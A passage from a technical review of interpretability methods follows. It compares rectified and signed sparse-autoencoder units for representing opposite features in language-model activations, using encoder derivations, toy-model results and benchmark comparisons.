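An SAE doesn't face this requirement, because its training allows reconstruction errors. Dorrell and colleagues show that a version of their problem with squared error is also convex, but they derive the ON–OFF threshold only for exact readout. The threshold can be roughly extended to squared error if the error has a weight of one and the split point and the readout constant both stay at rest. Each unit is then worth having only if the mean square of its side of x is greater than λ. Here that mean square is 0.04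 for "too high" and 0.000225 for "too low", so with λ at 0.001 the best solution keeps the "too high" unit and does not represent low pressure. The 2014 model also left one pole unencoded when its spike budget was too small. A rectified dictionary may therefore contain a single unit for an axis that has two poles, so a missing partner is not evidence that the other pole does not exist.

Because the model has no noise, it also cannot show whether a second cell would make the message more reliable. Gjorgjieva and colleagues address that question in noisy populations, but they keep the number of cells the same in each comparison.

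The comparison so far involves one variable, but a real population encodes many together, and a neuron might respond to a mixture of them. Another result in the paper covers the case where two variables are range-independent, meaning that the range of one stays the same whatever the value of the other. Suppose x and y both run from −1 to 1 and every combination of their extremes occurs. Neurons that encode x and y separately each need a baseline of 1, so their squared baselines add up to 2. Neurons that encode (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 each need a baseline of √2, so the sum is 4. Mixing doubles the sum, so each variable should have its own neurons, and one can then consider whether to split it.

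Concepts in text often fail this condition. A strongly Hebrew token is unlikely to also be strongly about Python syntax, so some combinations of extremes never occur, and the argument against mixing concepts no longer holds. The directions in a large dictionary also overlap, which the one-variable model ignores.

Like the earlier models, this one requires non-negative activity, which rules out signed units. The factor of 12 is therefore a pair's advantage over a single rectified unit with a baseline, not over a signed unit.

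## How one-sided and two-sided encoders work and what each costs

The models of neural coding have no signed units because neurons cannot send negative signals, but the designer of a dictionary can choose whether to use them. In an SAE, the two options differ in one term of the penalty that the encoder approximately minimises, and the designer can calculate many of the drawbacks of each before training.

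### From signed to non-negative dictionaries

Early sparse coding used signed activations. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned a dictionary from patches of natural photographs, and each entry could contribute with either sign. In 1999, Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung published non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative numbers in the entries or the activations. Entries then cannot cancel one another, so they tend to represent parts of an object. Patrik Hoyer combined this restriction with a sparsity penalty in 2002 and named the result non-negative sparse coding.

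A network can also rectify a value u without losing its sign by applying ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(u, 0), to both u and −u and keeping both results. Wenling Shang and colleagues proposed this method, called concatenated ReLU, for image-recognition networks in 2016. Each filter then produces a split pair.

Researchers brought non-negative sparse coding to language by applying it to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of single words. In *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) used vectors of 300 numbers. They kept the activations non-negative but let the dictionary entries contain negative numbers, a combination that Dorrell and colleagues class as semi-non-negative. This weakens Lee and Seung's rationale, because two dictionary entries can point in opposite directions and cancel.

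Zhang and colleagues' dictionary includes a "female" factor, whose activation is high for "queen", "actress" and "daughter", and zero for all the male words they tested. On this factor alone, "king" would look the same as a word with no gender. Adding the factor to "king" gave a vector whose nearest word was "queen". Subtracting the "profession" factor from "dancers" gave "dance", and subtracting the "military" factor from "soldier" gave "man". Both subtractions removed a quality rather than producing its opposite. These are a few chosen examples, but they are what we would expect of concepts with one pole.

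*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same non-negative method to BERT, a 12-layer language model. One factor responds to "left" in the sense of "departed". Its fourth-layer activation alone distinguished the verb from other uses of "left" with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5%, about the same as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. This concept has no opposite, so restricting its activation to non-negative values loses no information.

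### Why language-model SAEs have rectified units

Two 2023 papers helped establish the usual SAE design, and both used ReLU with a penalty on the sum of the activations. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied a one-layer transformer, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) mainly studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M.

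Bricken and colleagues tried several classical dictionary learning methods but preferred a simple autoencoder for two reasons. It can learn from very large datasets, in their case 8 billion activation vectors. It also resembles the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers inside language models, so it should be about as good as the model at reading features. They worried that a more powerful method might recover features the model cannot access.

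The first reason applies equally to signed units. The second gives rectified units some support, because the model's MLP neurons use ReLU, so each one responds to only one side of a direction. But two such neurons can respond to both sides, and the output of a signed unit with a dead zone is the difference between two rectified outputs. A signed encoder would therefore not be much more powerful than the model.

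The data may also have made ReLU seem natural. Bricken and colleagues collected their activation vectors after the ReLU in the model's MLP layer, so no entry was negative. But Cunningham and colleagues mostly used the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds its output to, and its entries can be positive or negative.

A common way of scoring units also suits rectified ones. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe the text on which a unit is active, then use the description to predict the unit's activation on other text. The unit's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. For comparison, they also scored random directions and individual entries of the residual stream, after replacing negative activations with zeros. A signed unit would need one description covering both sides, or a separate description for each.

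Dorrell argues on grounds of meaning, not convenience, that a component should contribute in only one direction. This argument fits Hebrew script well but pressure poorly.

### Five encoders on one input

Each encoder first computes a score for every unit,

u = r · (x − b) + e,

where r is the unit's encoder direction, e is its bias, and b is the reference vector. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the subtraction of b and use the decoder direction as r, which halves the memory the SAE needs. Bricken and colleagues let r differ from the decoder direction.

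The simplest four encoders differ only in how they turn scores into activations z:

- **ReLU:** z = max(u, 0).
- **JumpReLU:** z = u if u is at least a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise.
- **TopK:** z = max(u, 0) if u is among the k highest scores on this token, and 0 otherwise.
- **AbsTopK:** z = u if u is among the k scores furthest from zero on this token, and 0 otherwise.

Zhu and colleagues proposed a signed encoder called AbsTopK. They point out that TopK's rectifier seldom changes anything, because a large dictionary nearly always has at least k positive scores. TopK's ranking excludes the negative poles, because it puts a score of −1.5 below a score of 0.

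Bi-Jump-ReLU, the encoder that Wieciech and colleagues designed, separates the decision to be active from the size of the activation. Both depend on the projection t = w · (x − b), where w is the decoder direction. A gate computes π = αt + β and compares it with two thresholds:

- if π > δ₊, then z = max(g₊t + m, 0);
- if π < −δ₋, then z = −max(−g₋t + m, 0);
- otherwise, z = 0.

The gains g₊ and g₋ scale the two sides, and m is an offset they share. Training sets all these numbers separately for each unit.

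Suppose "The tyre has gone soft" produces the five scores in the table. The ReLU units have a bias of −0.5, which the table shows separately so that every encoder starts from the same scores. The JumpReLU threshold is 0.5, and k is 3. For Bi-Jump-ReLU, α is 2, β and m are 0, both gains are 1, and both thresholds are 1, except that the Hebrew unit has δ₋ = 4.

| Unit | Score | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Bi-Jump-ReLU |
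|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure (positive means too high) | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Vehicles | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Completed actions | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Hebrew script | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Invoices | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

For the pressure unit, Bi-Jump-ReLU computes π = 2 × (−1.5) = −3. This is below −1, so the unit is active on its negative side and outputs −1.5. The Hebrew unit's gate value is −1.8, which is above −4, so the unit outputs 0.

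The three rectified encoders miss the low pressure. AbsTopK detects it but also gives one of its three slots to "negative Hebrew", a value with no obvious meaning, and leaves out the completed action. This choice is best for reconstruction if the decoder directions are at right angles, because keeping −0.9 removes more squared error than keeping 0.7 (0.81 against 0.49). However, it makes the activations less useful to someone reading them. A per-unit threshold can avoid the problem if training places the Hebrew unit's lower threshold far below its resting value.

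The rectified encoders need a sixth unit to represent low pressure. If its encoder direction is opposite to the pressure unit's, it scores +1.5. ReLU then outputs 1.0 for it, while JumpReLU and TopK output 1.5, and TopK selects it instead of the invoices unit. With this sixth unit but none for "negative Hebrew", TopK represents this sentence better than AbsTopK does.

If every one-sided unit has a partner with the opposite sign, the one-sided and two-sided designs match exactly. Subtracting JumpReLU(−u) from JumpReLU(u) gives a signed unit with a threshold on each side. The same operation turns TopK into AbsTopK, provided k is no larger than the number of signed units. Concatenated ReLU is this construction without a threshold.

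The gate in Bi-Jump-ReLU needs an extra training term. It is a step function of π, so a tiny change in π usually has no effect on the output, and the reconstruction error provides no gradient for adjusting the gate. The sparsity penalty does act on the gate, in proportion to how far π lies outside the dead zone, but it only pushes gates shut. Wieciech and colleagues therefore open useful gates by adding a second reconstruction, which rebuilds x from those distances with a frozen copy of the decoder.

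### One step of proximal gradient descent

Zhu and colleagues derived the first four encoders from a single optimisation problem. With the dictionary fixed, the best activations for one input minimise

½‖x − (b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …)‖² + λR(z).

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. R(z) is a penalty that favours zeros, and λ sets its weight.

Proximal gradient descent solves this kind of problem by repeating two moves:

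1. Ignore the penalty and change the activations in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. If all the activations start at zero and the step size is 1, each one moves to uᵢ = wᵢ · (x − b), which is the coordinate along that unit's decoder direction.
2. Replace u with the vector v that minimises ½‖v − u‖² + λR(v). This is the proximal step, which balances staying close to u against the penalty.

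Zhang and colleagues and Yun and colleagues used FISTA, an accelerated version of this procedure, and repeated the steps many times for each input. Zhu and colleagues stopped after one round and let training choose the encoder direction and bias without tying them to the decoder, which gives an SAE encoder.

R determines whether the encoder is one-sided or two-sided. In all three usual designs, R includes a term that is infinite if any activation is negative and zero otherwise. Removing that term changes the second move as follows.

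| Penalty | With the non-negativity term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of activation sizes (L1) | max(u − λ, 0), a shifted ReLU | Move u towards zero by λ from either side, stopping at zero |
| Number of active units (L0) | Keep u if u ≥ √(2λ): JumpReLU | Keep u if its absolute value is at least √(2λ) |
| No more than k active units | Keep the k highest scores, rectified: TopK | Keep the k scores furthest from zero: AbsTopK |

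For the L1 penalty, the derivative of ½(v − u)² + λv is v − u + λ, which is zero at v = u − λ. If u is smaller than λ, this value is negative, so the best permitted value is 0. Every active unit therefore outputs λ less than its score u, an effect called shrinkage. Plain ReLU is the limit as λ approaches zero. In practice, each unit has its own learned bias instead of a common shift.

With the L0 penalty, the best output is either 0 or u. Choosing 0 leaves an error of u²/2, while choosing u leaves no error but adds a penalty of λ, so u is the better choice when u²/2 is greater than λ. With λ at 0.125, the threshold is 0.5, as in the example. An active unit outputs its full score, so there is no shrinkage.

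Similarly, when exactly k units must be chosen, the best choice is the k units with the largest squares, because keeping a unit reduces the error by u²/2. The non-negativity term forces negative scores to zero, so units with those scores are no longer candidates. For the soft tyre, the pressure unit then leaves an error of 1.5²/2, or 1.125, which is more than keeping any other unit could remove.

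The requirement that activations be non-negative is a separate design choice; neither the reconstruction error nor the preference for few active units requires it. Zhu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) conclude from this that standard SAEs discard half of the representation space. They illustrate the problem with a dictionary that has separate entries for positive and negative sentiment.

The derivation supports a weaker claim, because a rectified dictionary loses nothing if it contains both w and −w for every direction. The single proximal step also treats the two designs alike, because w and −w have scores u and −u, at most one of which is positive.

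One round gives only a rough answer when directions overlap. Suppose x − b is twice the decoder direction of unit 1, and unit 2's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with unit 1's. The scores are 2 and 1.2, so both units become active, although unit 1 alone could rebuild x − b. Further rounds would correct this. A learned encoder can avoid the error in a single pass if unit 2's encoder direction tilts away from unit 1. Bricken and colleagues found such tilts among units for similar kinds of base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits). Neel Nanda replicated their work in a comment published alongside it and found that a typical unit's encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.5.

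### Penalties and description length

As the pressure example showed, a signed unit and its split pair cost the same under an L1 or L0 penalty, so the retina's energy saving does not carry over. A penalty on squared activity and squared readout weights favours the signed unit. In the Dorrell and colleagues model of when a single channel is cheaper than a pair, the cost of the pair is proportional to √P + √N, where P and N are the mean squares of the positive and negative parts. Their model excludes signed units, but the same algebra gives such a unit a cost proportional to √(P + N). If the two sides are equal, the ratio is

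2√P / √(2P) = √2,

so the pair costs about 41% more. For a variable that is +1 on 1% of tokens, −1 on another 1% and otherwise 0, the costs are 0.200 for the pair and 0.141 for the signed unit.

The difference arises because the pair needs two weights and the signed unit needs one. It shrinks when one pole dominates. If the pressure coordinate is +2 on 1% of tokens and −1.5 on one token in 10,000, the pair's total penalty is only 7% higher. SAEs usually have decoder directions of fixed length, so the penalty on readout weights does not apply to them. The difference could matter in a network trained with weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights.

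Another way to compare the designs is to count the bits needed to record which units are active on a token. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k units out of n, so naming one choice takes log₂ C(n, k) bits if all choices are equally likely. With 64 active units:

- 16,384 signed units need 599.8 bits for the choice and 64 more for the signs, or 663.8 bits in total;
- 32,768 rectified units need 663.9 bits.

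Doubling the number of units adds almost exactly one bit per active unit, the same as adding a sign. The remaining 0.1 bits cover combinations in which both members of a pair are active. Recording activation sizes takes the same number of bits in either design. A signed dictionary therefore does not describe each token in fewer bits, even though it has half as many entries.

### Entries and parameters

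The signed design saves space in the dictionary itself. Suppose that a model has N features and that a fraction p of them form exactly antipodal pairs. A rectified dictionary needs H = N units. A signed dictionary needs one unit for each unpaired feature and one for each pair:

(1 − p)N + pN/2 = H(1 − p/2).

If a tenth of 32,768 features form opposite pairs, a signed dictionary needs about 31,130 units, 5% fewer than a rectified one. Halving the dictionary without losing any features would require every feature to have an opposite. If a signed dictionary half as wide does as well as a full rectified one, many features may have opposites, but the rectified dictionary may also have had more units than it needed.

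Bi-Jump-ReLU has three more parameters per unit than the rectified version of the same design: two thresholds and a second gain. In the version that Wieciech and colleagues built, the encoder reuses the decoder direction, so each rectified unit has about d parameters, where d is the length of the activation vector. The signed dictionary is smaller overall when

(1 − p/2)(d + 3) < d, which means p > 6/(d + 3).

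(One line of the paper's appendix has 2 instead of 6, but 6 follows from the line before it.) For d = 2,048, the break-even share is 0.29%. A rectified dictionary of 32,768 units has 67,108,864 parameters. If 96 of its features form 48 pairs, the signed dictionary has slightly fewer, 67,108,720.

The break-even share falls to about 0.10% if a unit has one threshold and one gain for both sides. If each unit also had a separate encoder direction, removing a unit would save about twice as many parameters, and the share for the full Bi-Jump-ReLU would be about 0.15%. AbsTopK adds no parameters to TopK, so even one pair would save parameters.

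These thresholds are so low that the extra parameters hardly matter. The formula's assumptions matter much more. It assumes that opposite features are exactly opposite and that training assigns both poles to one unit. No one can measure p directly, because that would require knowing the model's true features.

The computation needed to encode a token is proportional to the number of units, so making the dictionary smaller by a factor of 1 − p/2 reduces it by the same factor. Training a gated SAE requires an additional pass through the decoder for the second reconstruction, which Wieciech and colleagues estimate raises the decoder's share of the computation by a factor of about 1.5. Rectified gated SAEs have the same overhead, so it comes from gating rather than signed activations.

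### What a second unit adds

In a trained dictionary, each unit in a split pair has its own decoder direction, and the two directions need not be opposite. For example, high and low pressure might both indicate a need for repair, which would tilt both directions the same way. The comparisons in this section leave out this difference by treating a split pair as an exact copy of a signed unit.

In a two-dimensional toy space, let "too high" point along (1, 0) and "too low" along (−0.8, 0.6), so their cosine similarity is −0.8. A pair of one-sided units represents both poles perfectly. The best single direction for a signed unit, (0.95, −0.32), misses 10% of the squared length of each pole. Wieciech and colleagues give a general formula for this loss. If two directions have cosine similarity c ≤ 0, are equally common and never occur together, one signed unit loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their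 squared length. The loss is zero for exact opposites and one half for directions at right angles. A signed unit that represents two unrelated concepts therefore reconstructs them badly, but training may still produce such a unit if the dictionary has too few entries.

When the poles are not quite opposite, the pair gives a sparser description than a signed dictionary. The signed dictionary could recover the missing 10% by adding a unit along (0.32, 0.95) for what the two poles share. It would then have two entries, as the pair does, but every token about abnormal pressure would activate both of them and only one member of the pair. For an activation of size 1, the L1 penalty would be 1.26 with the signed dictionary and 1 with the pair.

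Two units can also be active together. Suppose a sentence describes one tyre with too much air and another with too little, and the model adds 2 times the "too high" direction to 1.5 times the "too low" direction. If the directions are exact opposites, the sum contains only the difference, 0.5, and no encoder can recover the two amounts from it. With the tilted directions above, the sum is (0.8, 0.9). Its dot product with (1, 1.33) recovers the 2, and its dot product with (0, 1.67) recovers the 1.5.

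These encoder directions differ from the decoder directions. If the encoder reused the decoder directions, it would compute scores of 0.8 and −0.1, and the "too low" unit would output zero. Encoding both poles at once therefore requires directions that are not exactly opposite and an encoder that can differ from the decoder.

Separate encoder directions also help reduce interference. The "too high" unit may need to avoid responding to text about high temperatures, and the "too low" unit to text about low sales. Each unit's encoder direction can be tilted away from the features that interfere with it, while a signed unit has to avoid both sets with a single direction.

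A pair of JumpReLU units can have different thresholds, and so can the two sides of a single Bi-Jump-ReLU unit. Wieciech and colleagues show that the Bi-Jump-ReLU gate needs only one threshold if its bias can vary. With α = 1, thresholds of 0.8 above rest and 0.4 below it are equivalent to a threshold of 0.6 on both sides and a bias of −0.2. The gate's bias does not affect the size of the activation, so this shift does not distort the output. TopK and AbsTopK have no fixed thresholds, because the cut-off on each token depends on the other scores. With these encoders, a bias can favour one pole, but it also changes the unit's output.

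The pair is harder to train because its two directions are learned separately. Reconstruction error changes a unit's decoder direction only on tokens where the unit is active, so each member of the pair learns only from its own pole. If high pressure appears on 1% of tokens and low pressure on one in 10,000, the low-pressure unit has a hundredth as many examples to learn from. A signed unit can learn the direction from the common pole and apply it to the rare one, which helps if the poles really are opposite but introduces error if they are not.

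## Tests on artificial data with known opposite features

An encoder's formula limits what a dictionary can represent, but isn't enough to predict what it will learn in training. Because a real language model's true features are unknown, researchers have used artificial data in which they choose the feature directions themselves. Some have studied where a small network places its features, and others have tested whether an SAE recovers opposite features that they put in the data.

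### Antipodal pairs in toy networks

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then rebuild the list. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Each network compressed the list x into h = Wx, where each column of W is the direction of one feature, and rebuilt x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

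The arrangement of five features in two dimensions depended on how often the features were zero. When they were almost never zero, the network gave the two most important features directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was zero 80% of the time, the four most important features formed two antipodal pairs. At 90%, all five formed a pentagon. In a larger network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, features tended to form antipodal pairs over a wide range of sparsity.

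The smallest case shows why opposite directions interfere so little. Suppose two features share one dimension, with W = [1, −1] and b = 0. Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the network rebuilds the features as max(h, 0) and max(−h, 0).

| True features | h | Rebuilt features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 |
| 0 and 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 and 0.6 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0 |

When two features have opposite directions and one is active, it pushes the other's output below zero, and the ReLU removes the error. If the directions were 60 degrees apart, the first input would produce a false 0.4 on the second feature. The opposite arrangement fails only when both features are active, because they cancel.

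Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate the error when each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Storing one feature and always reconstructing the other as zero gives an expected squared error of p. The antipodal pair gives 2p², because both features are wrong whenever both are active. The pair therefore has a lower error for any p below one half. At p = 0.05, its error is 0.005 instead of 0.05. This advantage depends on the ReLU. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, because the other feature contributes half the variance of h.

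Elhage and colleagues also tried features that could never be active together. With two such pairs in two dimensions, the network placed the members of each pair in opposite directions. It placed features that always occurred together at right angles, or side by side if there was no room.

The features in these pairs are unrelated in meaning. They became opposite because they rarely or never occurred together, and Hebrew script and Python syntax could become opposite in a language model for the same reason. If two features never occurred together, the activation vectors alone could not distinguish them from a single variable with two poles, because both would produce points on either side of a baseline along one line. A signed unit would reconstruct both features perfectly with one dictionary entry, but its positive and negative values would represent unrelated things.

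### Features that rarely occur together

Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was specific to their toy model, and later work supports them. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, gave a similar network 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, like those of the months of the year. The network formed antipodal pairs only when it had 6 to 10 dimensions. With fewer dimensions, it arranged the features in a circle, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension.

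The circle works because correlated features can help rebuild one another. If "December" is present, "Christmas" is more likely, so some overlap between their directions is useful. Prieto and colleagues also trained networks to record which of 10,000 words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but reappeared when training penalised large weights.

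That penalty favours shared directions. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires a direction of length about one for every feature, so the squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. If the features are instead projected onto a few shared dimensions, the squared weights add up only to the number of dimensions. Developers commonly train language models with such a penalty, so antipodal pairs may be less common in them than in the 2022 toy models.

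An SAE can also make unrelated features look partly opposite. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) used two features at right angles. The second was active 10% of the time when the first was active, and 20% of the time otherwise. An SAE with a single unit learned the first feature plus a small negative amount of the second. This is probably because the reference vector b absorbs the second feature's usual level, so the SAE can best correct for this by subtracting a little of the second feature when the first is active. A stronger sparsity penalty did not help, but an SAE with two units recovered both features.

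The blending that *Sparse but Wrong* found at low L0 also follows the sign of the correlation between concepts. A unit that represents one concept can therefore point partly away from another merely because the two seldom occur together.

### One signed unit or two rectified units per axis

Wieciech and colleagues ran three tests on artificial data. One was on detecting anomalies, which concerns monitors, and the other two were on whether one signed unit can replace a pair. In the signed-axis test, each vector had 512 entries and was a sum of contributions along 128 random axes. Each axis was active on 5% of inputs, so about six were active at once. An active axis was positive 70% of the time. The average size was about 1.1 for positive values and 0.7 for negative ones. Every entry also had added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

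Reconstruction error alone would not reveal whether a dictionary had recovered both poles at the right strength, so Wieciech and colleagues also measured a slope for each side of each axis. Let c be the true coordinate and ĉ the dictionary's estimate of it. The positive slope, γ₊, is the number that brings γ₊ĉ closest to c, in squared error, over inputs where c is positive:

γ₊ = average of (ĉ × c) / average of ĉ².

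The negative slope, γ₋, uses the same formula on inputs where c is negative. A perfect dictionary has slopes of 1. If the true values are 1 and 2 and the estimates are 0.8 and 1.6, the slope is 4/3.2 = 1.25, so a slope above 1 means the estimates are too small. A slope below 1 means the estimates are too large or contain errors unrelated to the true values. The measure becomes unstable when a dictionary hardly responds to one side, because both averages in the formula are then close to zero.

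For rectified dictionaries, the estimate could combine two units with opposite directions, so the measure did not penalise splitting. The table gives averages over repeated training runs, all with the same sparsity coefficient.

| Dictionary | Units | Reconstruction error | Positive slope | Negative slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified, plain ReLU | 128 | 0.018035 | 0.77 | −1.55 |
| Rectified, plain ReLU | 256 | 0.017257 | 0.89 | −2.09 |
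| Rectified, gated | 128 | 0.012981 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Rectified, gated | 256 | 0.009956 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Signed, soft threshold | 128 | 0.011087 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| Signed, gated | 128 | 0.009963 | 1.04 | 1.06 |

With 128 units, the rectified gated SAE misses the negative side. Noise alone contributes 0.1² = 0.01 per entry to the error, and leaving out every negative value would add about 0.0033, for a total of 0.0133. The observed error is 0.0130, about what we would expect from this failure.

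Doubling the number of units lets the rectified gated SAE recover both sides, and the signed gated SAE matches it with half as many. Their errors differ by 0.000007, no more than the variation between training runs. Both errors are about as low as the noise allows, so the comparison can't show which design would do better on a harder problem.

The plain ReLU SAE with 256 units also has room for every pair, but it fails to recover the negative side. Having enough units for split pairs therefore does not guarantee that training will find them. This result does not prove that plain ReLU SAEs always fail, because the same sparsity coefficient can affect each design differently.

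Signed activations are not enough on their own. The soft-threshold SAE is signed, but its slopes of about 1.25 mean that shrinkage reduces its outputs to roughly 80% of the correct size. A weaker sparsity penalty reduced the shrinkage but made more units active, while a slightly stronger one left many axes almost inactive. The gated design mostly avoids shrinkage because it penalises only the gate.

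Wieciech and colleagues gave the two poles different distributions to test whether a signed unit needs a separate gain for each side. A version with one shared gain did equally well, with an error of 0.009964 and slopes of 1.04 on both sides. This is unsurprising because the ideal gain is the same on both sides even when one pole tends to have larger values.

The test shows that training can halve the number of entries in the most favourable case, where every feature has an exact opposite. The 128 axes also fit easily into 512 dimensions, so the directions did not have to overlap much.

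### Many pairs in one plane

The pair-consolidation test has the opposite problem, because Wieciech and colleagues put all the pairs in a two-dimensional plane. With eight pairs and only one feature active at a time, a signed SAE with eight units learned one direction per pair, while a rectified SAE with 16 units learned a separate direction for each pole. The activations of a typical signed unit formed three groups: exact zeros, positive values and negative values.

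They then used 16 pairs and increased the number active at once. A pair counted as captured if a single unit met three conditions:

- its decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least about 0.9 with the pair's axis;
- its activation rose with the pair's true signed value;
- its sign was correct for both poles.

With two or more pairs active, the signed SAE captured fewer than 5% of pairs, so Wieciech and colleagues claim that one unit captures a pair only when one pair is active at a time. The best-matching unit still kept some information about the sign, since its activation had a correlation of about 0.55 with the true value.

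Much of this failure may occur because a plane has only two dimensions. If three of the axes lie at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, activating the axes at 0 and 90 degrees by 1 each gives the vector (1, 1), but so does activating the 45-degree axis by about 1.41. No encoder, signed or rectified, can distinguish these cases from the vector. In the signed-axis test, the signed gated SAE recovered the values of about six axes active at once, because 512 dimensions are enough to keep them distinguishable.

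No rectified unit could meet the third condition, so the test also doesn't show whether split pairs would hold up better under crowding. It does show that signed units don't always merge opposites when there are more units than pairs. A signed SAE with 32 units for 16 pairs deteriorated faster than one with 16 units, and Wieciech and colleagues suggest that it could represent a pair equally well with one unit or two.

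In another series of runs, they made the two features in each pair occur together more often, raising their correlation from −1 (never active together) to 0 (independent). As the correlation rose, the share of pairs captured by one unit fell gradually. The directions remained exactly opposite, so neither a single signed unit nor a rectified pair could have recovered both values when both features were active.

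### Data without opposites

Both tests assume that exact opposites exist, much as Zhu and colleagues do in arguing for signed units. They show what a signed unit can do with a two-sided axis, but they can't show how many such axes a language model has.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a larger benchmark, makes the contrary assumption that features don't come in opposite pairs. It generates vectors of 768 entries from 16,384 features, whose values are never negative. The features' directions are random and nearly at right angles. On average, a feature's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other is about 0.15. Many features can't occur together, such as "dog" and "bird" for a single animal, but they don't point in opposite directions. A signed dictionary would therefore have no pairs to merge, and any unit that used both signs would be combining separate concepts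 or responding to interference.

Neither kind of data matches the case that matters most for the choice of design, a large, crowded dictionary with some true opposites among many one-sided features. Researchers could test this case by planting a known share of opposite pairs in a benchmark like SynthSAEBench and checking whether signed units merge those pairs and leave the other features separate. They would also need to change the scoring, because the benchmark matches units to features by absolute cosine similarity and so gives full credit to a unit that points directly opposite its feature.

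## Reconstruction, unused units and task performance on language models

Two teams have also compared signed and rectified SAEs on activations from real language models. Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with rectified SAEs of the same width (number of units), while Wieciech and colleagues compared their signed gated SAE with a rectified gated SAE twice as wide. Signed units did at least as well in most settings, but many of the gains were small, and AbsTopK's performance looks very different in the two papers.

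### Measures of reconstruction

Both papers measure how well an SAE rebuilds activation vectors. Wieciech and colleagues report the share of variance explained,

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the activations).

The MLP output of Pythia-1B has a variance of about 0.145 per entry, so a rectified gated SAE with an error of 0.0419 has an R² of 0.711.

Both papers also report the loss recovered. The researchers replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how badly it predicts the next token:

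loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with SAE) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

"Loss with zeros" is the prediction loss after replacing the activations with zeros. In the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B, that loss is 11.76 and the original loss is 3.15, so an SAE that gave a loss of 4.01 would recover 90% of the difference. The measure is less useful at other sites, such as SmolLM3's attention output, where zeros raise the loss by only 0.037 and noise dominates the ratio.

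Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE keeps the information someone needs. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, found that reconstruction quality does not determine which linear readouts (classifiers that take a weighted sum of a vector's entries) still work after an SAE compresses the vector. Scores on practical tasks are therefore separate evidence from reconstruction quality.

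### AbsTopK at equal width

Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on two middle layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Every SAE had 16 times as many units as the activation vector has entries, from 8,192 for Pythia-70M to 40,960 for Qwen3-4B. They set k, the number of active units, to about a tenth of the number of entries, from 51 for Pythia-70M to 256 for Qwen3-4B.

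In Zhu and colleagues' reconstruction curves for layer 20 of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK had a lower error than both rectified designs, TopK and JumpReLU, for most values of k from 30 to 256, and it recovered more of the loss. The same ordering held in most of the other settings, though TopK and JumpReLU were sometimes competitive. The JumpReLU curves deserve some caution because Zhu and colleagues varied its sparsity by adjusting the threshold by hand. If they did this without retraining, the other units could not adapt.

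We would expect a signed dictionary to have an advantage at equal width, since it can represent up to twice as many poles with the same number of entries. It also passes on an extra bit, the sign, for each active unit. A rectified dictionary with twice as many units would be the natural control for both effects, but all the SAEs in this comparison had the same expansion factor.

Six of the seven tasks come from a public benchmark for SAEs. The table averages each score over the eight combinations of model and layer, and the last column counts the combinations in which AbsTopK beat both rectified designs. Higher scores are better throughout.

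| Task | What it tests | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU | AbsTopK best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal | Removing units to correct a biased classifier | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 8 of 8 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Removing units to disrupt one classifier but not others | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 8 of 8 |
| Unlearning | Suppressing hazardous biology knowledge but keeping other abilities | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 6 of 8 |
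| Absorption | Avoiding units that take over part of another unit's concept | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 6 of 8 |
| RAVEL | Changing one attribute of an entity but not the rest | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 6 of 8 |
| Sparse probing | Detecting a concept from a few units | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 6 of 8 |

AbsTopK wins 40 of the 48 comparisons, ties one and loses seven. The 2025 paper says that AbsTopK outperforms both alternatives across the entire suite, but its table contradicts this. On layer 6 of GPT-2 small, for example, TopK scores 0.80 on unlearning and AbsTopK scores 0.74. In their slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, Zhu and colleagues describe the results more accurately as "best or near-best".

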